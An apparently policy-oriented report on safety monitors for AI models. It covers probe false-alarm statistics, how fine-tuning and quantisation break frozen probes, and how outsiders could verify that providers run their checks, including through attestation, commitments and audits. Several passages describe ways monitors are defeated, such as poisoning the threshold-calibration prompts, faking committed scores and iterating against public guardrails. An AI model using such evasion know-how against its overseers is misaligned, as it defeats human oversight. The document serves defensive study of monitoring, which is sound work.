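About one alarm in 59 is correct. The whole cascade flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, which is close to the share of live traffic that Anthropic's production system would refuse. Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If it stops one reply, 5,000 out of 10 million exchanges end in an unnecessary refusal. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each alarm, the reviews take about 424 hours. If an alarm closes an account, 58 innocent customers lose their accounts for every guilty one.

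For half the alarms to be correct, the cascade could flag at most one harmless exchange in 117,000. A drafter who requires "most alarms" to be correct unknowingly sets this limit, which would change whenever the amount of misuse changed. It is better to specify the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, because neither depends on how common harm is.

The second stage's 1% false-alarm rate applies only to exchanges the first stage has already flagged, which are likely to be the confusing ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations might wrongly flag 10% of these exchanges, and the cascade would produce 50,000 false alarms. The rule should set limits for the whole cascade, and the tester should run the stages together.

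### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms in n independent harmless tests. Its true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n tests without a false alarm is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Harmless tests without a false alarm | 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate |
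|---|---|
| 23 | 12.2% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 5,990 | just under 0.05% |

This is why Gao set no thresholds for ST-WebAgentBench. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting them, so even zero false alarms in those cases couldn't certify a false-alarm rate of 10%. Without a threshold there could be no alarms, and a careless report could have presented that as a false-alarm rate of zero.

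A single false alarm raises the number of tests needed to certify a false-alarm rate below 1% from 299 to 473. The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred prompts made by changing the names in one template are closer to one test than to 300.

The same formula works for missed attacks. If a monitor catches all of 29 independent harmful cases, it catches at least 90% of such cases, with 95% confidence. A monitor that catches none of 38 probably catches fewer than 8%, so the AgentDojo result is informative despite the small sample.

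A large provider can easily find harmless examples because almost all its live traffic is harmless. Good harmful examples are harder to find, so a rule should state how many the tester needs and who supplies them.

### What model updates do to a monitor

A test result applies to one version of a model. Providers regularly fine-tune their models and quantise them (store the weights at lower precision to cut running costs). Both change the activations but leave the probe unchanged.

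In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested this in June on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes requests, personal data, and prompts that the model should refuse, then updated the models in twelve ways without retraining the probes. Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, and seven used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Of those seven, three kept the added weights separate, three merged them into the model, and one applied LoRA to a quantised model (QLoRA). With several layers and repeated training runs, this made 2,520 comparisons.

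| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three groups of methods) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate or merged | −0.037 to −0.038 | 43% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 13.75% |

The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for personal-data probes, but in only 8% for refusal probes. The drop in AUROC often understated the loss at a strict setting. For harmful-prompt probes, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, while detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

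Duan recovered most of the lost performance by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitting a mathematical map from the new activations back to the old ones, and giving the mapped activations to the original probe. This repaired all 111 damaged monitors in a separate set of 216 comparisons, by the lenient standard of regaining at least half the lost AUROC. The study covers only two fairly small models, and three of the quantisation methods ran only on Qwen.

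#### The threshold can fail while AUROC holds

Duan's main results concern AUROC and don't show what happens to a fixed threshold. If an update adds 2 to every score, AUROC doesn't change because the ranking of cases stays the same, but many more harmless cases cross the threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updating a model can change how often a safety probe raises false alarms. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, kept the probes and thresholds fixed, and compared 16 pairs of public model versions in 18 tests. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one.

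| Update | False-alarm rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model to chat model | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | Roughly tripled | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | Fell by about 95% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In the last case, an ordinary version update halved the monitor's detection rate. An operator tracking complaints about wrong refusals would have seen fewer of them. Duan's criteria, which use AUROC, would have flagged none of the 18 tests.

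Some of these updates are more drastic than a provider would normally make while a monitor is running. Eight of the ten large increases came from the first group of tests. In that group, six of the seven updates turned a base model into a chat model, and the researchers gave both versions plain text without the usual chat formatting. In the second group, which mostly updated models that already followed instructions, six of nine tests stayed within a factor of two. All the models had at most 9 billion parameters.

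Shire and Kim didn't test quantisation, but there is reason not to exempt it. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) describes a small language model that decided whether to approve commands. Quantisation lowered its AUROC from 0.895 to 0.830 and raised the share of dangerous commands it approved from about 41% to 89%. The verdicts came from the model itself rather than a probe, but the shift is of the same kind.

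The simplest repair is to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. This requires no new labels, and in all nine tests of the first group it brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target. It doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, which fell from 39.6% before the first Mistral update in the table to 35.1% after the update and reset. Duan's mapping method didn't reliably restore the false-alarm rate, so an operator who uses it still has to check the threshold.

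Attackers can also target the stored prompts used to set the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the set, the threshold rose above every harmless prompt's score, and the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### A re-testing rule

These results support a rule in which every update triggers a cheap test and a failed test triggers more work:

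1. Before an update reaches users, the operator runs the monitor at its existing threshold on stored sets of harmless and harmful prompts. An update means any change to the weights, their precision, the chat format, the standard system prompt, the probe or a later stage of the cascade.
2. If the false-alarm rate has moved beyond a stated margin, the operator resets the threshold on the harmless prompts. It then measures both rates again, using prompts that played no part in the reset.
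3. If the monitor still catches too few harmful prompts, the operator repairs or retrains the probe and repeats the test. The update waits until the monitor passes.
4. A new base model needs a new probe and a full test.

The first step should include harmful prompts because false alarms can drop either when a monitor improves or when it stops working. The number of harmless prompts needed depends on the permitted false-alarm rate. At 1%, a thousand harmless prompts should produce about ten false alarms, and twenty or more would occur by chance only about once in 300 tests. At 0.1%, the same precision requires about 10,000 prompts.

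Counting alarms on stored prompts is an imperfect test. Across the layers Shire and Kim examined in their first group, it identified 94% of the monitors whose false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC identified 2% of them. Counting alarms also cleared 89% of the other monitors.

Providers could automate the test for customers' fine-tuned models because it takes few resources. A provider that can't test them all immediately could start with those at greatest risk. Duan trained a model to predict which monitors an update would damage. When only 30% of the monitors could be tested, choosing them by the model's predictions caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did. Duan recommends using such predictions only to decide what to test first.

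The operator should also repeat the test at fixed intervals, even when the model has not changed. AgentDojo's false-alarm rate nearly doubled on new tasks with the same model and threshold, and customers' habits change too. Someone other than the team that maintains the probe should control the stored prompts.

### Naming the technique or setting a result

A drafter can require operators to use activations, or can require a detection result and let them choose the method.

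One argument for naming the technique is that tests are unreliable. Wu and Wei found that on several public safety datasets, probes were close to perfect after training on 32 examples, often because the words alone revealed the answer. They had to build six harder datasets to distinguish good probes from mediocre ones. If a regulator picks an easy dataset, a poor monitor will pass. Tests also include only the attacks that someone has thought of, and a provider that knows the test can train for it.

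Activations may also be the only usable evidence of some behaviours, such as the hidden lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied. Probes and text classifiers tend to make different errors, so a rule that requires both keeps a second layer of defence that a provider might otherwise drop as soon as the first passed the test.

The argument for requiring a result, rather than the use of activations, is that the public wants fewer successful attacks, and using activations doesn't guarantee that. On AgentDojo, Gao's text-based monitor and main activation monitor each caught two of 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. At the 10% setting, the text-based monitor caught 22 and the activation monitor caught 20, so a duty to use activations would have added nothing there. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.824 and 0.942 for a frozen probe after fine-tuning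 attacks, compared with 0.813 for a classifier that used only the words. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), four standard kinds of probe failed to identify the quantised models that had become dangerous, and the researchers had to rely on tests of the models' behaviour.

Gao also points out that a model computes its activations from the text it receives. If the weights are fixed, the activations can't contain information about future behaviour that the full text lacks, so an ideal text classifier could do at least as well as one that reads activations. Activations helped on two of Gao's datasets because real classifiers aren't ideal. The argument doesn't cover Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment, because the difference between the lie and the honest denial lay in the models' weights.

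For harmful content and misuse, where testers can collect good examples, a requirement should focus first on results. The drafter would set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate for the whole system. An independent tester would keep a secret set of test cases, replace it regularly and also test the system against attackers who adapt to the defence. A provider that can meet the required rates without a probe should be free to do so.

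Requiring providers to check a model's activations as well as its text makes sense where a comparison on the same cases shows that the activation checks catch harm the text-based system misses. Hidden lying is the best candidate so far. Even then, the requirement must specify a minimum performance for the probe, or a provider could comply with one trained on 32 examples.

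## How an outsider can confirm that a provider ran the check

To find out whether a safety check protected a particular exchange, an outsider needs to know whether the stated model produced the reply, whether the check ran on that exchange, and whether the provider acted on any alarm. A provider can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. It might serve the model it advertises but switch off the probe for a large customer who complains about refusals, or run the probe on every exchange but never read the alarms.

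Most technical work so far tries to verify that the provider ran the model it claims to, because cheating on this saves money. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists some ways to cheat, such as using a smaller model, lowering numerical precision, skipping layers, or reusing a stored answer to a similar request. Skipping a linear probe saves almost nothing. A provider would skip it to avoid wrong refusals, or by accident because of a bug. Several verification methods work by making cheating cost as much as honest service, but this doesn't deter a provider from skipping a check that costs almost nothing to run.

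| Method | Stated model used? | Check run on this exchange? | Alarm acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples of replies | Yes, if the weights are public | No | No |
| Auditors with access to logs | Yes, if the logs are honest | Yes, if the logs are honest | Yes, including what staff did |
| Signed statements from protected hardware (remote attestation) | Yes, if the model runs inside it | Yes, if the check runs inside it | Automatic blocking only |
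| Records fixed in advance and opened at random (commit-and-open) | Yes, statistically | Only with changes to the existing protocol | Only if the record includes the action |
| Mathematical proofs of the computation (zero-knowledge proofs) | Yes | Yes, if the proof covers the probe | Automatic blocking only |

A customer can do little without the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for models sold as a service, found only one suitable method in the literature it covered. The customer sends the same prompts to the API and to a copy of the weights, then uses a statistical test to check whether both sets of replies could come from the same model. With ten samples per prompt on average, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. A customer of a closed model has no weights to compare with, so the test can show only that the API has changed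 since the customer's earlier samples. Neither comparison can reveal that a probe is missing, because removing it leaves ordinary replies unchanged.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

The most direct method is to let an outsider work inside the provider. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

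An evaluator with access to the right logs can trace an alarm from the score and the threshold in force at the time to the reviewer's decision and what happened to the account. No cryptographic method covers the last two steps, because staff carry them out and must record them themselves. Some promises are easy to audit with logs. For example, an evaluator could compare timestamps to test whether OpenAI meets its 30-minute target for internal alerts.

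METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. An evaluator who can't read customers' exchanges could still confirm that each one has a score and that each alarm led to some action, but could not judge whether a reviewer was right to dismiss an alarm. Without access to the architecture, an evaluator may also struggle to confirm which layers a probe reads.

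Evaluators can avoid some of this problem by creating the exchanges themselves. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing which model a provider runs, the auditor sends queries as an ordinary user would, then reveals its identity as soon as the reply arrives and demands proof about the computation behind it. An embedded evaluator could similarly send harmful test prompts and check the logs for the resulting alarms, without using any customer's data. But a provider that recognises the test accounts can treat them better than other accounts.

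#### Who controls the findings

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators. Unlike METR, those in the lowest tier need approval to publish, and they do narrow investigations. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

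These terms were in dispute until shortly before the announcement. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

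Evaluators' financial ties to providers are a further difficulty. Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. The arrangements are also voluntary. A rule that relies on evaluators should therefore specify who chooses them, who pays them, and whether they may publish a finding that the provider skipped its checks.

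Even independent evaluators who work from logs depend on the provider to keep complete logs and not alter them. The remaining methods try to reduce that dependence.

### Remote attestation

A trusted execution environment isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. When it loads a program, it computes a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. This hash is called the measurement. In remote attestation, the hardware platform signs a statement containing the measurement. An outsider then checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one they expect.

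#### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied this to safety filters in March. They had in mind a user who talks to somebody else's AI agent and has only the developer's word that a filter is running. Their system works as follows:

1. The developer puts a public, open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program. The wrapper handles everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, including its use of tools.
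2. The protected hardware loads the wrapper and records its measurement, m. The developer's private agent loads afterwards as secret data, so m doesn't depend on it.
3. For a request x, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a reply r. The hardware then signs a document that contains m and d = Hash(x, r).
4. The user checks that the signature leads back to the hardware platform, that m matches the hash of the published code, and that d matches the message they sent and the reply they received.

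If all of this matches, the reply came from the published wrapper. Jin and colleagues tested the system by changing a line of the guardrail, corrupting the signed document and altering the reply. Verification detected the tampering in all 210 trials.

Running the guardrail and writing the reply took 25% to 38% longer in the protected area than on an ordinary server. In one test, the average time to write a reply rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds, though times varied widely between runs. Signing added about 100 milliseconds, and the user's verification took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much because the protected area needs more memory, but the price was still only 19 cents an hour. The overhead for a large model running on protected AI chips can't be predicted from these figures.

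Jin and colleagues stress that a valid proof shows only that the guardrail ran, not that the agent is safe. Llama Guard 3, the guardrail in one of their tests, caught just 54% of unsafe content. The performance standard must set how good a check has to be. Because the code is public, a malicious developer can also keep testing the agent against it until harmful replies get through. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the agent run commands inside the protected area and bypass the guardrail.

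The proof covers automatic blocking, since the measured code decides what to release. It doesn't cover anything staff do later, and it reveals little about which model the agent uses.

#### Moving a probe inside the protected hardware

Proof-of-Guardrail attests a text filter. In the experiments, the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard and GPT-5.1 over outside APIs. The signature therefore showed that the wrapper had requested a verdict and acted on it, but the user had to trust the outside company to run the real classifier.

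This arrangement doesn't work for a probe, because a probe needs activations and an API returns only text. The model's forward pass has to run inside the protected hardware, next to the probe. The measurement would have to cover the model's weights, the probe, the layers it reads, the pooling rule, the threshold and the code that stops a reply. If the measurement left out the threshold, the provider could raise it above any possible score and still present a valid signature.

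The components for outside confirmation exist. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that NVIDIA documents confidential computing for its H100 and B200 chips, but found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock did not offer attested inference through their APIs. Microsoft comes closer with an Azure service, described in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), that runs a language model in protected hardware and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved. Such a list could naturally be extended to include a probe and its threshold.

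Any weakness in the hardware also weakens the attestation, and because a provider has physical access to the machines, it may be able to attack them cheaply.

#### When the code is secret

Proof-of-Guardrail works only if users can compute the expected hash from published code. Frontier providers are unlikely to publish their weights or probes, and they have good reason not to, since attackers could practise against a public probe. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that when the weights and probes are secret, the customer can confirm that a program with a certain hash is running but can't tell what it does, and so has to trust whoever supplied the hash.

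A simple remedy is to let an auditor inspect the probe and its software in confidence and publish the hash of the approved version. Any change to the model or threshold would produce a new hash. This suits a rule requiring a new test after every update, because the auditor could withhold approval until the new version passes.

Imamura proposes a method that removes the need for that trust in a person. The developer gives the source code to two programs that run in protected hardware and have public code. One builds the software and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the build. The other runs automated tests on the same source and signs a statement with the source hash and the results. A customer can then confirm that the running software passed those tests, without seeing its source, by checking that the two source hashes match and that the running software matches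 the build.

So far, Imamura has shown this only for a security scanner examining Python code. The design also accepts model weights as input, so in principle a test could measure a probe's detection rate on a secret set of prompts. Because a developer can run many tests and show only the favourable results, Imamura recommends that whoever relies on the certificates set the tests in advance.

### Committing to records before an audit

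Having a provider commit to its records before anyone asks for them also stops it from rewriting them, and needs no special hardware. This is usually done with a Merkle tree. The provider hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. Changing any record would change the root. To reveal one record later while keeping the others private, the provider hands over that record and the neighbouring hashes on its path to the root, about 20 for a million records.

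#### Liu's protocol

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, April 2026) used such a tree to detect a provider that advertises one model and serves a cheaper one. The records come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set (131,072 features for the largest model tested). Each feature is a learned direction in activation space, and some correspond to recognisable concepts.

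While serving a reply, the provider records the 32 strongest features at each token, using a published layer. It builds a tree from these records, ties them to the hashes of the prompt and reply, and sends the root along with the reply. The verifier chooses random token positions only after receiving the root. The provider then opens the records for those positions, and the verifier scores the features against 96 public reference patterns. If the features differ too much from what the advertised model should produce, the verifier rejects the session.

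The provider must commit to its evidence before it learns what the verifier will check. In an earlier scheme called SVIP, the verifier asks for evidence from the model's hidden state only after the model has replied, so a dishonest provider can serve everyone from a cheaper model and run the advertised one only when a verifier asks. Liu tested 11 cheating set-ups, and the SVIP-style check missed all of them, while the version with a prior commitment caught them all. In any audit of logs, a provider can similarly fill in missing entries if it learns which ones the auditor wants before it has fixed them.

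In the main tests, Liu's protocol rejected all 17 substitutes, including some trained to imitate the advertised model's features. It added at most 2.1% to processing time when the server handled 32 requests together, but 18.5% when the server handled one at a time. The tested models had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the frontier models a regulator would want to use the protocol on.

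The commitment doesn't prove that the opened features came from the text the customer received. A provider could write the reply with the cheap model and run the advertised one alongside it just to produce the records. Liu argues that this would save almost nothing, because running the advertised model in parallel took 97% as long as honest service on the test system.

#### What a safety check would need

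That economic answer fails for a safety check, because a provider that wants fewer alarms can run the advertised model, invent a low probe score and commit to that score without spending more. Liu's protocol would need several changes to provide evidence about a safety check.

- **The contents of the record.** It would have to contain the hashes of the prompt and reply, the version of the probe, the score, the threshold, the time and the action taken. The 32 strongest features are generally not enough to recompute a probe's score, because the probe uses the whole activation vector.
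- **A way to test the score.** The auditor would have to run the committed model and probe again on the opened exchange and compare the results. They won't match exactly, since different chips and software round numbers differently. In Liu's honest runs the features typically drifted by about 2%. The rule would have to set a tolerance and say what happens when a score lies so close to the threshold that rounding decides the outcome.
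- **A complete list.** Nobody can draw an exchange that the provider left out of the tree. The number of records should match an independent total, such as the token counts that Ansari found all four large API services report for each request. Customers could also keep the root as a receipt.
- **Early commitment.** A root that the provider publishes once an hour shows that the score existed by the end of the hour, when a harmful reply may already have reached the customer. To show that the check could have blocked the reply, the commitment has to come with the reply or before it.

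The replay also needs the original text, which some customers' contracts forbid the provider from storing. *IMMACULATE* allows the provider to delete its cached messages after a set period if nobody asks for an audit, but even brief storage may breach those contracts. For these customers' exchanges, an auditor could inspect only the scores and actions, and do the full replay on its own test exchanges instead.

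Newer methods suggest that the overhead of committing won't be an obstacle. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to every intermediate value in a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds. The provider later opens the values along a path through the network, and the client checks them in about 12 milliseconds. In principle, such a path could end at a probe's score. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports an overhead of about 1% for a 13-billion-parameter model and a detection rate of 96% for the changes tested.

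### How many records to open

Suppose a provider skips the check on 1% of exchanges and an auditor opens n records at random. The chance of finding at least one skipped check is

1 − 0.99^n

which is 95.1% for 300 records. The total number of exchanges hardly matters, so the same 300 openings work for a provider with a million exchanges or a billion. Rarer omissions need more openings:

| Share of exchanges that skip the check | Openings needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
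|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The calculation holds only if the provider committed to the records before the auditor selected which ones to open, the auditor selected them at random, and an opened record reliably shows whether the check ran. Without the prior commitment, the provider could wait for the list of 300 exchanges, run the probe on just those, and pass the audit.

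If 300 openings reveal no omission, the auditor can be fairly confident that the provider skipped the check on less than 1% of exchanges. Out of 10 million exchanges, nearly 100,000 could still have gone unchecked.

A provider may also skip the check only for certain groups. If it exempts one customer with 0.01% of its traffic, 300 openings from the whole pool have only a 3% chance of catching this. The auditor should therefore draw separate samples from groups where an exemption is likely or dangerous, such as security professionals with special access, staff and evaluation runs.

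Auditors also need a separate sample of 300 records from the committed list of alarms. If a check flags 0.05% of exchanges, 300 records drawn at random from all exchanges will contain an average of 0.15 alarms, so auditors would usually learn nothing about what the provider does with alarms. They still need the sample from all exchanges, because a provider could otherwise shorten the list of alarms by recording false scores.

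### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that an output came from running a model it has committed to on a given input, without revealing the weights. Unlike attestation, it doesn't require trusting a chip maker, and a forged proof has a negligible chance of passing. A linear probe adds so little computation that a proof already covering the forward pass could also cover the probe's score and its comparison with the threshold with little extra work.

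Proving the forward pass takes the most computation. Liu puts the overhead of one established type of proof at 1,000 to 10,000 times the original computation. Specialised systems have lower overhead. According to *TensorCommitments*, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a 10.2-second run of Llama-2-13B, or 79 times as long. *Sable* (November 2026) reports proofs that take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference they cover. At the lower end of its tests, proving less than two seconds of inference took about a minute and a half.

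These figures come from different models, machines and baselines, so the fall from a thousandfold to fiftyfold does not measure the rate of progress. Generating proofs on ordinary processors is also slow for small models. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a model with 0.27 billion parameters ran at 57 tokens a minute with proofs.

Proving every exchange would take far too much computation, even if each proof took only 50 times as much as the inference, but a provider could prove a random sample. Proving one exchange in 1,000 would add 5% to the total computation at that ratio, and would double it if each proof took 1,000 times as much as the inference.

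*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves work in another way, by committing to a whole run and then proving only randomly chosen layers, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. This works well for detecting a substituted model, because most of its layers would differ, but a missing probe affects only one small step. If the probe is one of 80 parts of the computation and the auditor samples 8 at random, nine audits in ten will miss its omission. Such a protocol would have to include the probe in every sample.

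An outsider also needs to confirm that the check ran before the reply was released. *FlashProve-Next* states that its proof shows possession of a valid record of the computation, not which chip did the work, and points out that a cheater would save nothing by reconstructing the record later. A provider could therefore release a harmful reply unchecked, run the probe only when an auditor asks for proof, and still produce a valid proof of the score. To prevent this, the proof has to refer to a score that the provider committed to before releasing the reply.

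### How ready the methods are

In September, Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI models while they run by how soon providers could deploy them. Fifteen build on technology already in commercial use. The methods for verifying what a provider ran are among the least mature. Ansari also rated each of the 20 against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user, and someone who fine-tunes the model.

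| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate / partial / inadequate / not applicable |
|---|---|---|
| Attested inference in protected hardware | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years | 2 / 6 / 1 / 3 |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Needs research, about 5 to 10 years | 0 / 6 / 3 / 3 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Needs research, about 5 to 10 years | 0 / 0 / 3 / 9 |
| Output filtering | Deployable now | 2 / 5 / 5 / 0 |

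The deployer is the adversary that matters for verification because it runs the model and would be the one to skip the check. Across 20 mechanisms and three capability levels, only 11 of 60 ratings against a deployer are "adequate". No mechanism is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources, and only three, including attested inference, offer even partial protection. Output filtering is adequate only against the least capable deployer, because anyone who hosts the model can switch the filter off.

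Anthropic and OpenAI already monitor internal activations on their own servers, but ways for outsiders to see those checks are still immature. Ansari found no provider offering such monitoring through an API and calls it research-stage, which is accurate for what customers can buy or inspect.

The ratings deserve moderate trust. Ansari assigned them alone, and a second rater reviewed the readiness of only seven mechanisms, agreeing on five. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 with small disagreements weighted less and 0.53 with all disagreements weighted equally. With only seven items, one more disagreement would have changed either figure noticeably. The second rater didn't review the adversary ratings, some of which look odd. For example, attested inference is rated adequate against a deployer of medium capability but not against a weaker one. Ansari also left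 Microsoft's Azure out of the evidence, so the estimate of two to three years for attestation may be too cautious.

A rule that has to work before attested inference is widely available could start with commitments, which take little compute and need no new hardware. The provider would commit to a score and an action for every exchange, and an evaluator it doesn't choose would pick at random which records to open. The evaluator would also send its own harmful test prompts, replay those exchanges in full, and trace each alarm to whoever handled it.

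## Checks on models that run on the user's device

When a model runs on a phone or laptop, often without a network connection, an evaluator has no provider's server to inspect. How the model reached the device determines who chooses the software that runs it.

### How models reach a device

The operating system can supply a model as a shared service. An app sends the service a prompt and receives a reply, but never handles the weights. Apple's Foundation Models framework works this way on iPhones, iPads and Macs, as does Gemini Nano, Google's model for Android, which runs in a system service called AICore. The operating system's developer chooses and updates both the model and the checks around it.

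A developer can also put a model inside an app. Apple's *Foundation Models* overview describes how to export an open-source model and run it on the device through the same interface as Apple's own. Users may not notice that the app's developer, rather than Apple, chose the weights. The overview doesn't state whether Apple's safety checks cover these models, so a rule addressed only to Apple could miss them.

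Finally, users can download a model's weights and run them with software of their choice. All of these arrangements can exist on one laptop.

### What Apple and Google document

Apple calls its checks guardrails, and its *SystemLanguageModel* reference page describes them as controls that flag sensitive content in the model's input and output. In *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers, an Apple safety engineer said that Apple trained the guardrails itself and that "input" includes the developer's instructions, the prompt and any tool calls. The output check can catch harmful replies to prompts that got past the input check. In June 2026, Apple said that it uses separate guardrail models for different languages.

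Google's *Gemini Nano* page describes a similar arrangement, in which AICore applies "safety signals" to the request before the model runs and to the response afterwards. The page doesn't explain how Google computes these signals.

Neither company mentions activations in these documents. Apple's phrase "guardrail models" suggests separate classifiers that read text, but either company could use a probe without telling developers. Limited computing power would hardly be an obstacle, since a linear probe needs little computation even compared with a small model.

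#### Whether developers can turn the checks off

App developers can partly turn off the safety checks on Apple's on-device model through a guardrails setting they pass when they create the model in their app. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one person reported errors on more than half of prompts about camping. Another found that an early test version refused to name the capital of France but answered the same question about Gondor and Westeros. A reply that appears to come from Apple's framework team recommended a permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news, and described this as turning the guardrails off. The model may still refuse, because the setting doesn't change its weights.

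The permissive setting works only when the app asks for plain text, according to a developer's post from August 2026, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*. If the app asks for structured data, such as a name and a date of birth in separate fields, the default guardrails still apply. The developer's app could therefore describe the snooker player Judd Trump in a sentence but not fill in a player card for him. A developer in the forum for Apple's *Foundation Models* framework reports that Apple's cloud model has no such setting.

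Google's page doesn't mention a way for developers to turn off AICore's checks. Apple and Google still hold developers responsible for their own apps, and Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes them "solely responsible" for the user experience. A drafter shouldn't copy this division of responsibility into a rule on internal-state checks, because an app developer who receives only text from the system service has no activations to check. The rule has to require Apple or Google to run the probe, and it should state whether they may let developers turn it off for some tasks.

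Developer documentation is also weak evidence that a check works. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) proposes a way to audit the privacy of AI built into operating systems. Its evidence grades rise from a policy statement to a documented design, then to a record of actual operation, and finally to a full validation with tests designed to make the control fail. A published log format without any collected logs counts only as design evidence. By that standard, the Apple and Google pages show at most how the companies designed their guardrails.

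### What keeps a check in place on a locked device

A phone with a locked bootloader checks a digital signature on its system software before running it, so an altered inference service shouldn't start. Google also allows only certain system packages to connect directly to AICore, Android's inference service, and changes that list only through a full Android update. An ordinary app can send prompts through the official interface but can't remove a probe.

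Encrypting the weights protects against someone copying the model to another machine and running it without the check. But the device has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the protection depends on who can read the device's memory while they are decrypted. A trusted execution environment can prevent even the operating system from accessing the decryption key and, in some designs, the running model.

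Updates let the maker repair a probe or threshold on all the phones that install them, but phones in use at the same time may then have different models. Apple lists three versions of its system model, one for iOS 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. Each would need its own probe test. The check may also change when the model doesn't. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reports that requests that used to work began triggering guardrail errors around the release of iOS 26.5, for which Apple lists no new model. This is only one person's report, but it supports applying the re-testing rule to guardrail changes too. A rule can set a deadline for releasing a repair, but it can't guarantee that a phone without a connection will install it.

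#### When the owner controls the operating system

Phone owners who replace or modify the operating system decide what code runs the model, so they can leave out the probe or ignore its score. Chung and Badhe exclude this level of control from their audits and warn that a result for one level of access doesn't apply to a stronger one. A certificate for the phone as sold therefore gives no assurance about the same phone running modified software.

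Protected hardware may remain secure even when the device's owner controls the operating system. It can keep the model encrypted unless the approved code, including the check, is going to run. This no longer helps if the weights have already been copied off the device unencrypted, because another machine can run them without the check.

### Proof of execution on a very small device

In June 2026, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, showed how a cheap device could prove that it ran a particular model even if most of its software is untrustworthy. Remote attestation covers only the software a device has loaded. A proof of execution also covers what that software computed:

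1. The verifier sends a request that names a function, F, and contains a fresh challenge, so that the device can't reuse an old proof.
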